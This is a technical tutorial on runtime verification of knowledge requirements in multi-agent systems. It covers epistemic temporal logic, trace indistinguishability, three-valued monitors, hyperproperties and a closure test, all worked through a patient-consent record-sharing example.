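# Checking at runtime whether an agent knows what it is required to know

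## Traces, observations, knowledge and monitors

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A monitor, usually a small program alongside the system, reads an execution step by step and raises an alarm when the execution breaks a formal requirement. Most such requirements concern events, such as that every request gets an answer or that a door stays locked until someone enters a code. Others concern what an agent knows when it acts. An agent is any component that observes part of the system and acts on what it observes. For example, a hospital's software agent may share a patient's record only if it knows that the patient consented. A log can record the consent, the message that reported it and the sharing, but not what the agent knew. Finding the consent in the log shows only that the patient consented, which the agent may not have known when it shared the record.

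A rule can also require knowledge without mentioning it. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) describes a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank, so it declines to pay her. The bank's rule mentions only her balance. Yet a machine that paid without knowing the customer had enough money would also pay in some situation that it cannot distinguish from this one, where the customer has too little. To follow the rule, the machine must therefore know that a customer has enough money before it pays.

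"Knowledge" here means information. On Moses's account, a designer can ascribe it to a ten-line program without supposing that the program has a mind. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) start with two requirements. First, what an agent knows at a given time must depend only on its local history, which consists of the information it started with and the events it has observed since. Second, an agent can know only what is true, which is the usual distinction between knowledge and belief.

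### Three traces and three systems

A proposition is a basic fact that holds or fails at each step. The consent case needs three: c (the patient gives consent), m (the agent receives a confirmation message) and d (the agent shares the record). A *trace* is an infinite sequence of steps, where each step is the set of propositions that hold at that moment.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Every later step |
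|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | {c} | {m} | {d} | {} |
| t2 | {} | {m} | {d} | {} |
| t3 | {} | {} | {} | {} |

In t1 the patient consents, the confirmation arrives and the agent shares the record. In t2 the patient never consents, but a confirmation arrives anyway (perhaps a clerk ticked the wrong box) and the agent shares the record. In t3 nothing happens. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a terminating execution as an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever. Here, empty steps fill the rest of each trace instead.

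A *system* is the set of all traces that the agent and its environment can produce. The *run* is the one trace that is actually happening. Three systems will be enough:

- System 1 = {t1, t3}. A confirmation arrives only after real consent.
- System 2 = {t2, t3}. Every confirmation is false.
- System 3 = {t1, t2, t3}. Some confirmations are genuine and some are false.

The agent sees m and d but never c. Its *observation* of a trace is the trace with the propositions it cannot see deleted from each step. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) writes agent a's observation of a step σ as σ ∩ AP_a, where AP_a is the set of propositions visible to a. With AP_a = {m, d}, deleting c from t1 leaves {}{m}{d}, and t2 gives the same sequence.

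Two traces are *indistinguishable* to an agent at step k if the agent's observations from step 1 through step k are the same in both. So t1 and t2 are indistinguishable at every step. Traces t1 and t3 are indistinguishable only at step 1, because at step 2 the message arrives in one trace but not the other.

Comparing whole prefixes of equal length assumes synchronous perfect recall, meaning that the agent remembers all its observations and notices every step, even one at which it sees nothing. Other assumptions about memory and time give different results. Under synchronous perfect recall, the agent can learn something from seeing nothing. For example, if the run is t3 in System 1, the agent sees nothing at step 2 and can rule out t1 because it noticed that the step occurred.

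### Saying when something holds

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for requirements on traces. A formula holds or fails at a particular step of a trace, and a few operators refer to later or earlier steps. In the table, ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds now and always from now on | G ¬c at step 1: true on t2 and t3, false on t1 |
| F φ | φ holds now or eventually | F d at step 1: true on t1 and t2, false on t3 |
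| P φ | φ holds now or held at some past step | P c at step 3: true on t1, false on t2 and t3 |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds until then | ¬d U c at step 1: true on t1, false on t2 and t3 |
| φ W ψ | either φ U ψ, or φ holds for ever | ¬d W c at step 1: true on t1 and t3, false on t2 |

The last two rows differ only on t3. "Until" requires consent to come eventually, and on t3 it never does. "Weak until" has no such requirement, so an agent that never shares anything satisfies it. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) defines W from U and G in this way. P includes the present step, as in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014). Steps are numbered from 1 here, though some authors start from 0.

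In t1 the proposition c holds only at step 1, so it is false at step 3, when the agent shares the record. The operator P is important because the agent needs to know P c at step 3, that is, that the patient consented at some point.

### What the agent knows

Epistemic temporal logic adds one operator to LTL, the knowledge operator K_a, with the reading "agent a knows that". Its definition uses nothing beyond the notions already in place. K_a φ holds at step k of trace t in system S if φ holds at step k of every trace in S that agent a cannot distinguish from t at step k. In symbols, with t[1..k] for the first k steps of t:

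S, t, k ⊨ K_a φ if and only if S, t′, k ⊨ φ for every t′ in S such that obs_a(t′[1..k]) = obs_a(t[1..k]).

Take the run t1 at step 3, when the agent has observed {}{m}{d}, and ask whether K_a P c holds.

In System 1 the candidates are t1 and t3. The agent has seen a message that t3 does not contain, so only t1 is left. P c holds at step 3 of t1. The agent therefore knows that the patient consented, and has known since step 2.

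In System 3 the candidates are t1, t2 and t3. The message again rules out t3, but t1 and t2 both fit the observations, and P c fails at step 3 of t2. The agent does not know that the patient consented, and it never will, because no later observation will distinguish t1 from t2.

System 2 contains t2 but not t1. An agent in System 2 that makes the same observations knows that the patient did not consent, because t2 is the only trace there that produces those observations.

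| System | Traces that fit {}{m}{d} | What the agent knows at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | t1 | that the patient consented |
| System 2 | t2 | that the patient did not consent |
| System 3 | t1 and t2 | neither |

The key comparison is between System 1 and System 3, which have the same run and the same log, even if the log is complete and includes c. An auditor reading that log in System 3 would see that the patient consented and the agent then shared the record, and would find nothing wrong. But the agent did not know that the patient had consented. It would also have shared the record on t2, so it was only by luck that it had consent on t1.

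An example from Moses shows the same dependence on what else could have happened. Four agents in a row each hold a number, and the agent at one end must print the largest number and nothing else. It holds 75, and its neighbour sends a message saying that the neighbour's own value is 100. If each agent's protocol is to pass along the larger of its own value and any value it has received from further up the row, this message is enough for the end agent to know that the maximum is 100. If the neighbour merely reports its own value, the message is not enough, since a third agent might hold 150. If the row might be longer than four, even all four values are not enough. What the agent knows after receiving a message therefore depends on the rules by which all the agents send messages, and those rules are part of the system rather than the message.

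Three facts follow directly from the definition. Whatever an agent knows is true, because the run is always one of the traces that the agent cannot distinguish from the run. Within a fixed system, what an agent knows depends only on its observations. In System 3, for example, the agent knows the same things at each step of t1 as at the same step of t2. The third fact, which Bollig proves and calls non-forgetting, is that if an agent knows φ at some step, then at every later step it knows that φ held at some point.

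Adding traces to a system can also destroy knowledge of a plain fact such as P c, but can never create it, since each new trace is one more in which the fact might be false. System 3 is System 1 with t2 added, and that addition alone removes the agent's knowledge. So anyone who claims that an agent knew something needs to describe the system and justify leaving out the traces it excludes.

### Requirements on a trace and requirements on a set

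Clarkson and Schneider define a *trace property* as a set of infinite traces, the acceptable ones. A system S meets a trace property T if every trace of S belongs to T, written S ⊆ T. One of their examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. We can check each trace on its own by looking for a file read with a later network write. Every LTL formula defines a trace property. The formula ¬d W c, "no sharing before consent", holds on t1 and t3 but not on t2, so System 1 meets it, while System 2 and System 3 do not.

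Some requirements are not trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider compare two promises a service provider might make. "The mean response time in each execution is less than one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all executions is less than one second" is not, because whether a slow execution is acceptable can depend on how fast the others are. For such cases they define a *hyperproperty*, which is a set of sets of traces. Each member is an acceptable system, and a system S meets a hyperproperty H if S ∈ H. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) defines trace properties and hyperproperties in the same way.

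Every trace property T has a corresponding hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of T, which the same systems meet. If a system meets a trace property, so does any system with a subset of its traces, because removing traces cannot introduce a bad one. This does not hold for hyperproperties in general. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system always outputs the secret bit instead, it has only a subset of the original traces, but it reveals the secret.

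The consent example behaves in the same way if the patient's consent is itself confidential. Suppose the agent must never know that the patient consented, G ¬K_a P c. System 3 meets this requirement because a false confirmation is always possible there. System 1 contains only some of System 3's traces, yet it violates the requirement at step 2 of t1. No trace property could accept System 3 and reject System 1, so this requirement is a hyperproperty. Some requirements that contain K_a are trace properties, however, and a test is needed to determine whether a given requirement is one.

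### The three verdicts of a monitor

A monitor is a procedure that reads a run as it unfolds and, after each step, outputs true, false or undecided. Requirements are about infinite traces, but at any moment only a finite part of the run exists. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdicts by all possible continuations of the run. The verdict is true if every continuation satisfies the requirement, false if none does, and undecided (their word is "inconclusive") otherwise.

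A monitor for "no sharing before consent", ¬d W c, that sees all three propositions and assumes nothing about the system answers as follows.

| Run | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | true | true | true | true |
| t2 | undecided | undecided | false | false |
| t3 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

On t1 the requirement is satisfied at the first step, because the patient has consented and nothing the agent does afterwards can count as sharing before consent. On t2 the agent violates the requirement by sharing the record at step 3. On t3 the requirement holds, but the monitor can never report this, because at each step the agent might still share the record at the next one. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading here, since it would not distinguish a requirement that can no longer be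 violated from one that has not been violated so far. Definite verdicts are final, because once every continuation of a prefix satisfies the requirement, so does every continuation of any longer prefix that extends it.

A monitor that observes less but has a model of the system can give the same three verdicts. In Bollig's version, the monitor receives only an agent's observations. It returns true if the requirement holds on all system traces consistent with those observations, false if it fails on all of them, and undecided otherwise. It therefore returns true or false exactly when an observer with the same observations and model would know the answer.

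The model can help a great deal. In System 2, a monitor that sees only m and d can answer false after step 2, one step before the record is shared, because the message leaves t2 as the only possible trace and on t2 the agent is about to share without consent. In System 3, the same monitor never reaches a verdict, even after the message and the sharing. A requirement is *monitorable* if a definite verdict always remains reachable, and one can check this before building anything.

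### Judging a run and judging a system

People easily confuse the question of whether the agent knew on this run with the question of whether the system meets the requirement on all its runs. An example is the requirement that the agent shares the record only if it knows that the patient consented, G(d → K_a P c), where → means "implies". The table shows the answer for each run separately and, in the last column, for the system.

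| System | Run t1 | Run t2 | Run t3 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | holds | (cannot occur) | holds | met |
| System 2 | (cannot occur) | fails | holds | not met |
| System 3 | fails | fails | holds | not met |

The requirement holds on t3 in all three systems because the agent never shares anything. Someone who recorded only t3 would find no fault, even though two of the three systems are faulty. A run on which the requirement holds therefore does not show that a system is correct, although a single run on which it fails is enough to show that the system is faulty.

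According to Bauer and colleagues, judging a run against an ordinary LTL requirement means checking whether one sequence belongs to the set of acceptable sequences, while model checking judges a system by checking whether all its possible sequences belong to that set. Model checking is usually far harder because it requires a precise description of the system, and the number of states to explore often becomes infeasibly large. Runtime verification uses only the observed run, so it works even on a black box, a system whose inner workings nobody has described.

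Part of that advantage is lost when the property being checked is about knowledge. The t1 column has "holds" in one row and "fails" in another, although the sequence of events is the same. Someone who has the full log of t1 but doesn't know whether System 1 or System 3 produced it cannot tell whether the agent knew, even though the question is only about that run.

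## Writing the requirement: who must know what, and when

Two people could apply the rule "The agent may share the record only if it knows that the patient consented" to the same system and reach opposite verdicts. They might disagree about what the agent sees, how much it remembers, or whether consent still counts after the patient has withdrawn it. Anyone who writes the rule as a formula has to settle these points.

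### Syntax and satisfaction

Formulas of epistemic temporal logic follow this grammar, in which p is any proposition and a is any agent:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ | Y φ | φ Since φ | K_a φ

X means "at the next step" and Y means "at the previous step". "φ Since ψ" is the mirror image of until: ψ held at some point, and φ has held at every step after it. (Most authors write S for this operator, but here S stands for the system.)

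| Formula | Holds at step k of trace t in system S if |
|---|---|
| p | p is in the k-th set of t |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at step k of t |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ both hold at step k of t |
| X φ | φ holds at step k+1 of t |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ k of t, and φ holds at every step from k to j−1 |
| Y φ | k is at least 2 and φ holds at step k−1 of t |
| φ Since ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≤ k of t, and φ holds at every step from j+1 to k |
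| K_a φ | φ holds at step k of every trace in S that agent a cannot distinguish from t at step k |

The other operators are abbreviations. F φ is "true U φ", G φ is ¬F ¬φ, and P φ is "true Since φ". A system meets a formula if the formula holds at step 1 of every trace. Only the clause for K_a refers to traces other than t.

Logics differ in their basic operators. Bollig starts from strict versions of until and since, which concern only later or earlier steps, and defines the rest from them. KLTL, an existing epistemic logic that Bozzelli and colleagues examine, has no past operators, so a specifier using it cannot write P c directly and would have to add a proposition that stays true once the patient has consented.

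### Five requirements

The table uses two new propositions that the agent does not see. The proposition w holds at a step where the patient withdraws consent, and s is some secret event.

| Requirement | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Knows-that | G(d → K_a P c) | When the agent shares the record, it knows that the patient consented |
| Knows-whether | G(d → (K_a P c ∨ K_a ¬P c)) | When the agent shares the record, it knows whether the patient consented |
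| Third-party | G(d → K_u P c) | When the agent shares the record, u, who does not see the sharing, knows that the patient consented |
| Detection | G(w → F K_a P w) | When the patient withdraws consent, the agent eventually knows it |
| Ignorance | G ¬K_a P s | The agent never knows that the secret event happened |

Some of these requirements are trace properties and others are not, and it takes a separate test to tell which are. To compare the requirements on the three systems, let u be a privacy officer who receives a copy of every confirmation, so that AP_u = {m}, and let the secret be the consent. The comparison omits the detection requirement because nobody withdraws consent in these systems.

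| Requirement | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-that | met | not met | not met |
| Knows-whether | met | met | not met |
| Third-party | met | not met | not met |
| Ignorance, with s = c | not met | met | met |

Knows-whether is the wrong formula for a consent rule. In System 2, the agent shares the record knowing that the patient did not consent, and the formula permits this. Knows-whether suits other rules, such as one that the agent may not close a case until it has found out whether the patient consented.

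It also helps to describe who can answer a question. In one of Bollig's examples, agent b receives a signal at step 3 only if a hidden bit is 1, while agent a receives the same signal whether the bit is 0 or 1. At step 3, b knows the value of the bit and a does not, but a knows that b knows it. Agent a cannot act on the bit, but it knows that it can ask b.

The third-party requirement mentions only the officer's knowledge, but meeting it also depends on what the agent knows. Like the cash machine that Moses describes, the agent must know that the condition for its action is met. Here the condition is that the officer knows of the consent, so the agent must know that the officer knows, K_a K_u P c, before it can safely share the record. If copies of the confirmation sometimes get lost, the agent cannot conclude from its own copy that the officer received one.

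The ignorance requirement forbids the agent to know that the secret event happened, but allows it to know that the event did not happen. On t3 in System 3, the agent sees no message at step 2 and knows from then on that the patient did not consent, and the requirement is still met. To keep the agent from knowing either way, a specifier has to write G(¬K_a P s ∧ ¬K_a ¬P s), which System 3 violates.

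Real specifications often combine these forms. Lomuscio and Penczek (2015), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, use the dining cryptographers, a protocol by which three people find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. Each announces whether two coin tosses agree, and a payer announces the opposite of what they see. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid. For cryptographer 1, the requirement is

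G((odd ∧ ¬paid₁) → X(K₁(paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁ paid₂ ∧ ¬K₁ paid₃)).

Cryptographer 1 must learn that one of the other two paid, but must not learn which one. Both requirements can be met because an agent can know that "A or B" is true without knowing that A is true or that B is true.

### Whose knowledge, and what that party sees

The third-party requirement in System 1 is a convenient test case for the remaining choices. At step 3 of t1, the officer has observed {}{m}{}. Only t1 fits these observations, so she knows that the patient consented, and the requirement is met.

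Now suppose she receives no copies, so AP_u is empty. She observes {}{}{} on both t1 and t3, and the patient did not consent on t3, so she cannot know whether the patient consented and the requirement fails. The agent still knows of the consent. Only the list of what she sees has changed; the system and the agent's behaviour are the same. That list should contain what actually reaches her, and m can appear in a log without having reached her.

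An agent can meet a knowledge requirement by observing its own action. Take a system with just two traces, {c}{}{d}{}… and t3. No confirmation arrives, but the agent shares the record only where the patient has consented. At step 3 the agent observes d, which happens only on the trace with consent, so K_a P c holds and the knows-that requirement is met. The agent's evidence for the consent is its own act of sharing. If the agent should have known before it acted, the formula should be G(d → Y K_a P c). The formula fails in this system because at step 2 the agent has observed {}{} on both traces. System 1 meets it, since the confirmation arrives one step before the sharing.

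### How much the party remembers

*Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three memory assumptions. A memoryless agent forgets everything before its current state, an agent with perfect recall remembers its whole history, and bounded recall lies between the two.

Suppose the officer sees m again but is memoryless. At step 3 of t1 she has only her current observation, {}, which also fits t3, so she no longer knows that the patient consented and the requirement fails. If she remembers her last two observations, {m}{}, she still knows. If the agent had waited one more step before sharing, two observations would not have been enough. An agent built on a language model may lose knowledge in the same way, because it can work with only a limited amount of text at a time.

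In some formalisms, this choice depends on how the system is modelled. Lomuscio and Penczek say that an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state of the system in which the agent's local state is the same as its current one. Such an agent remembers exactly what the modeller has put into its local state. If a tool uses this definition and the local state is just the latest input, the tool is checking a memoryless agent, even if the specifier intended otherwise.

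Perfect recall does not always require an agent to store its history, which grows without limit. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) describes the standard alternative, which is to keep the set of states the system might currently be in and update it at each step. For a finite-state system, this set has bounded size. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that two histories can end in the same state and still differ on whether some event occurred. To evaluate formulas about the past, the stored set must therefore record that difference as well.

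### Whether the party notices time passing

The examples so far assume synchronous observation. Bollig also defines an asynchronous version, which erases steps with empty observations before comparing histories, so the party may not know how many steps have passed.

The difference matters when an agent can learn something from an event not happening. Suppose patients who refuse send an objection r at step 2, which the officer sees, and patients who consent send nothing. The two traces are {c}{}{d}{}… and {}{r}{}{}…. At step 3 of the first trace, a synchronous officer has observed {}{}{}. An objection would have arrived by now, so she knows that the patient consented. An asynchronous officer has observed nothing, which also fits step 1 of the second trace, before the objection arrives. She therefore does not know that the patient consented, so the third-party requirement fails.

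Moses gives a similar example in which every message takes one clock cycle and agents forward only values larger than any they have already sent. An agent with a clock can then learn that 100 is the largest number in the network merely because nothing larger has arrived by time 3. The synchronous reading is reasonable for a component that has a clock and uses timeouts, but it overstates what a component knows if that component wakes up only when a message arrives.

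### Past consent or current consent

P c remains true after the patient withdraws. "The patient consented and has not withdrawn since" is ¬w Since c.

The difference appears if we add to System 1 the trace {c}{m, w}{d}{}…, on which the patient withdraws consent just as the confirmation arrives. The agent sees m but not w, so it cannot distinguish this trace from t1. At step 3 it knows P c, because the patient consented on both traces, but it does not know ¬w Since c, because the patient withdrew consent on the new trace. So the extended system meets G(d → K_a P c) and violates G(d → K_a(¬w Since c)). The violation occurs even on t1, where the patient does not withdraw consent, because the agent cannot rule out a withdrawal.

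If the rule is about current consent, either news of a withdrawal must reach the agent before it acts, or the system must prevent withdrawals between confirmation and sharing. This holds even if withdrawals are rare.

### Knowledge now or within D steps

The basic detection requirement has no deadline. The version with a deadline is G(w → F≤D K_a P w), where F≤D φ means "φ holds now or within the next D steps".

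Bollig and colleagues show that a reliable alarm exists if and only if the system meets the formula with deadline D. They consider faults that an observer cannot see, and a withdrawal of consent can be treated as such a fault. An alarm is a rule that turns each sequence of the agent's observations into "on" or "off". It must be off as long as no withdrawal has happened, and on from D steps after any withdrawal. If the formula holds, an alarm that is on exactly when K_a P w holds meets both conditions. Conversely, suppose that a correct alarm is on. Every trace with the same observations must then contain a withdrawal, because otherwise the alarm would be on in a trace without one. So the agent knows that the patient withdrew.

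Their examples also show that detection without a deadline can be very weak. To adapt them to the consent case, suppose a notice n, which the agent sees, follows every withdrawal after a finite number of empty steps, with no upper limit on that number. The traces are {c}{w}{n}{}…, {c}{w}{}{n}{}…, {c}{w}{}{}{n}{}… and so on, together with {c}{}{}…, on which nobody withdraws. The agent eventually learns of every withdrawal, so the basic requirement is met. But for any D, the notice takes longer than D steps on some trace, so no version with a deadline is met.

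Deadlines make sense for detection, where the agent is supposed to react to something. They make less sense for the knows-that requirement, because G(d → F≤D K_a P c) would let the agent share the record first and find out afterwards, when it can't take the record back.

### Laws of knowledge

Certain laws hold whatever the system. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, list the standard ones:

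- K_a φ → φ: what the agent knows is true.
- (K_a φ ∧ K_a(φ → ψ)) → K_a ψ: the agent knows what follows from its knowledge.
- K_a φ → K_a K_a φ: if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection).
- ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ: if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not (negative introspection).

Introspection holds because, if an agent cannot distinguish t from t′, the same traces are indistinguishable from each, so K_a φ has the same truth value on both. In System 3, for example, the agent does not know at step 3 that the patient consented, and it knows that it does not know this. These four laws hold under all of the memory and timing assumptions above.

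Non-forgetting, K_a P φ → G K_a P φ, holds under perfect recall but not in general. For example, the memoryless officer knows of the consent at step 2 of t1 but not at step 3. Even perfect recall does not preserve knowledge of facts that can change. If the patient can withdraw consent unseen at step 3, the agent may know at step 2 that consent stands and no longer know it at step 3, although it has forgotten nothing. An agent under a rule that requires current consent therefore cannot rely on an earlier check.

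Synchrony matters for another law, K_a X φ → X K_a φ. If the agent knows that φ will hold at the next step, then at the next step it knows that φ holds. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is valid for synchronous agents with perfect recall, but not for those with perfect recall alone. For example, suppose the patient always consents at step 2 and the agent sees nothing. At step 1 the agent knows that the patient will have consented by the next step. An asynchronous agent cannot tell when that step has arrived, so at step 2 it does not know that the patient has consented.

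### Does the agent have to work it out?

The law that agents know everything that follows logically from their knowledge is also the basis of the main objection to K_a. The definition of K_a implies that they know every logical truth as well. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe why this is a problem in practice. Real programs have limited computing time, and cryptography depends on an eavesdropper being unable to factor a large number, even though its factors follow from what she has seen.

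Suppose the confirmation contains a very large number, which is a product of two primes if the patient consented and of three if not. The patient consented either on every trace where the agent sees a given number or on none of them, so K_a P c is true as soon as a two-prime number arrives, but an agent that cannot factor the number cannot tell whether the patient consented. Under the definition, the agent is also treated as if it had a complete description of the system. In System 1 the agent knows of the consent because false confirmations never occur there, even if nothing in its program depends on that fact.

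The usual reply is that K_a describes the information available to the agent, not what the agent has computed. Moses notes that most programs never enumerate possible scenarios and that their designers may never have heard of epistemic logic. K_a covers only the first of the two jobs he gives a designer: making the required knowledge available to the agent, and then making sure the agent detects that it has this knowledge.

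The reply is good when K_a P c is false. In that case no agent with those observations, however clever, could have known that the patient consented, which is enough to establish a violation of the knows-that requirement. When K_a P c is true, it follows only that the agent could in principle have worked it out. The reverse holds for the ignorance requirement. If the system meets G ¬K_a P s, no amount of computing will reveal the secret, but if the system violates it, the secret may still be safe in practice because extracting it could take too long.

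Logicians have proposed stricter notions of knowledge for cases where computation matters. One is explicit knowledge, which Fagin and Halpern introduced in 1988. An agent explicitly knows φ if K_a φ holds and φ is in the set of formulas the agent is aware of. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, also discusses this notion. Another is algorithmic knowledge. The agent has an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when asked about φ, and it knows φ if the answer is "Yes". The algorithm is sound if "Yes" implies that K_a φ holds and "No" implies that it does not. A sound algorithm may answer "?" for any formula.

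Halpern and Pucella recommend the algorithmic version when the modeller can say what the agent computes. Their example is the standard model of an attacker on a security protocol, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he already has, but cannot break the encryption. The attacker's algorithm searches for a way to derive a given message by these steps. When the agent's algorithm is unknown or makes no difference, they find awareness more suitable. Its weakness is that the modeller has to justify the awareness sets.

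For a consent agent, the algorithmic version has the practical advantage that an ordinary monitor can evaluate it. If the agent must run a check before sharing, and the log records the result, let y mean that the check has returned "Yes". The requirement is then G(d → P y), which an ordinary monitor can handle because it contains no knowledge operator. Someone still has to show that the check is sound for the system in question. A check that returns "Yes" whenever a confirmation has arrived is sound in System 1 but not in System 3.

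## Testing whether the requirement concerns one trace or a set of traces

All five requirements contain a knowledge operator, and what an agent knows depends on traces other than the run. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) says that system requirements related to knowledge "cannot be judged in terms of individual system executions", which is right for four of the five. The knows-that requirement is an exception if the agent sees its own act, because a system then meets it exactly when each of its traces, taken alone, satisfies an ordinary LTL formula. Trace properties are much easier to check than hyperproperties, so it helps to know which kind a requirement is before choosing tools for it.

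### The closure test

If a system meets a trace property, so does every subset of its traces. Any union of systems that meet the property also meets it, because every trace in the union is acceptable. One counterexample to either condition shows that a requirement is not a trace property.

Conversely, any requirement that is closed under both subsets and unions is a trace property. Lück (2020), in *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics*, calls a formula flat if a set of traces satisfies it exactly when each trace in the set satisfies it alone, and observes that a formula is flat if and only if it is closed under both. To see why, take a requirement that is closed under both, and let T be the set of traces t for which the one-trace system {t} meets it. If a system S meets the requirement, then by closure under subsets so does {t} for every t in S, and therefore S ⊆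 T. If S ⊆ T, then S is a union of one-trace systems that meet the requirement, so S meets it by closure under unions. Closure under unions must include infinite unions, because "the system has only finitely many traces" is closed under subsets and under the union of any two systems but is not a trace property.

This argument gives a quick way to find the only trace property that a knowledge requirement could be. In a one-trace system, the agent has no alternatives to consider, so it knows everything that is true, and K_a φ means the same as φ. T is therefore the set of traces that satisfy the formula after every knowledge operator is deleted. The requirement is a trace property exactly when it is equivalent to this simpler formula on all systems.

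| Requirement | With the knowledge operators deleted | Closed under subsets? | Closed under unions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-that (agent sees d) | G(d → P c) | yes | yes |
| Knows-whether | G(d → (P c ∨ ¬P c)), true on every trace | yes | no |
| Third-party | G(d → P c) | yes | no |
| Detection | G(w → F P w), true on every trace | yes | no |
| Ignorance | G ¬P s, the secret event never happens | no | yes |

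For knows-whether, the three systems already contain the counterexample. Systems 1 and 2 each meet the requirement, but their union, System 3, does not.

Testing the third-party requirement takes one more trace. Let t4 be {}{m}{}{}…, on which a false confirmation arrives and the agent does not share the record. The privacy officer u sees m but not d. The system {t1} meets the requirement because consent is certain there, and {t4} meets it because the agent does not share the record. The system {t1, t4} does not meet it. The officer has observed {}{m}{} by step 3 of either trace, so on t1 the agent shares the record while she does not know of the consent.

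For detection, take the two traces {c}{w}{}… and {c}{}{}…, and suppose the agent sees nothing on either. A system containing only one of these traces meets the requirement, but a system containing both violates it, because the agent never finds out whether the patient withdrew. The same is true if the requirement has a deadline.

The ignorance requirement, by contrast, can hold for a set of traces and fail for a subset. The set of all traces meets it because every trace with the secret event s has a counterpart that is identical except that s is missing, and an agent that cannot see s cannot tell the two apart. A system whose only trace contains s does not meet it. Merging systems that each meet the requirement preserves it, because any trace without s that kept the agent ignorant in one system is also in the merged system.

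The last two columns show this pattern because adding traces can destroy knowledge of a plain fact but cannot create it. Removing traces therefore cannot break a requirement that only demands such knowledge, and adding traces cannot break one that only forbids it.

### Why the knows-that requirement is a trace property

Deleting the knowledge operators turns the third-party requirement and the knows-that requirement into the same formula, but only the knows-that requirement is equivalent to that formula. The system {t1, t4} shows the difference. The agent sees d, so at step 3 it can distinguish t1, where it is sharing the record, from t4, where it is not. It therefore knows of the consent, and the knows-that requirement is met.

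In general, if d is in AP_a, a system S meets G(d → K_a P c) if and only if it meets G(d → P c). The first implies the second because whatever the agent knows is true. For the converse, suppose that S meets G(d → P c) and that d holds at step k of some trace t in S. Let t′ be any trace in S that the agent cannot distinguish from t at step k. The agent sees d, so d also holds at step k of t′. P c then holds there too, because S meets G(d → P c). Since t′ was arbitrary, K_a P c holds at step k of t.

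G(d → P c) means that no sharing comes before consent, and it is equivalent to ¬d W c. So someone who writes the knows-that requirement and checks a whole system against it is checking the ordinary rule about events.

The proof works for any formula φ in place of P c, including ¬w Since c for current consent and formulas that contain a knowledge operator. With K_u P c as φ, it shows that a system meets the third-party requirement if and only if, at every sharing, the agent knows that the officer knows of the consent. Removing K_a still does not give a trace property, because K_u remains.

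The proof depends on who sees d. An officer who saw every sharing would be in the same position as the agent, and her requirement would also reduce to G(d → P c). An agent may fail to see d if d stands for something that happens after the agent's part is over. For example, the agent might place the record in a queue for another component to send later. If d marks the sending, the agent's requirement is like a third party's.

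Part of the dining cryptographers' requirement reduces in the same way. Cryptographer 1 hears all the announcements and knows whether she paid, so she can tell when an odd number of the announcements are "different" and she did not pay. Requiring her to know in that case that one of the other two paid is equivalent to requiring that one of them did pay. The requirement that she not know which one paid does not reduce. A subsystem in which cryptographer 2 always pays would violate it, so the requirement as a whole is not closed under subsets.

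### The Knowledge of Preconditions Principle

The equivalence is an instance of what Moses calls the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle. If φ is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then so is the agent's knowledge of φ. The cash machine that must know a customer's balance is one example. Similarly, in a legal system that jails people only for crimes they committed, judges must know that a defendant committed the crime before they jail him, even if no statute mentions what judges know.

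Moses calls a fact a necessary condition for an action in a system if the fact holds at every point of every run at which the agent performs the action. An action is *conscious* if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it, so if the agent has the same local state at two points, it performs the action at both or at neither. Conscious actions in this sense do not require awareness. Moses proves that the principle holds for every conscious action in every system. Suppose an agent performs a conscious action without knowing φ. Then φ is false at some point where the agent has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, the agent performs it there too, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

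An action can satisfy this assumption in two ways. The first is for the agent's observation at each step to include its own act, as in the proof above, which makes the act conscious. The second is for the agent to follow a deterministic protocol, in which what it has seen so far determines its next action. Moses adds that the agent must be able to move at every step.

The difference matters for the stricter formula G(d → Y K_a P c), which requires the agent to know of the consent one step before it shares the record. Seeing d does not help, because d has not happened yet at that step. This formula is not a trace property, because the earlier system with the traces {c}{}{d}{}… and t3 violates it, although each trace alone satisfies it. The agent's observations up to step 2 are the same on both traces, but it then shares the record on only one of them, so its observations do not determine what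 it does. If they did, an agent that shared only after consent from an earlier step would always know of the consent at the step before sharing. For such agents, checking the events would again be enough.

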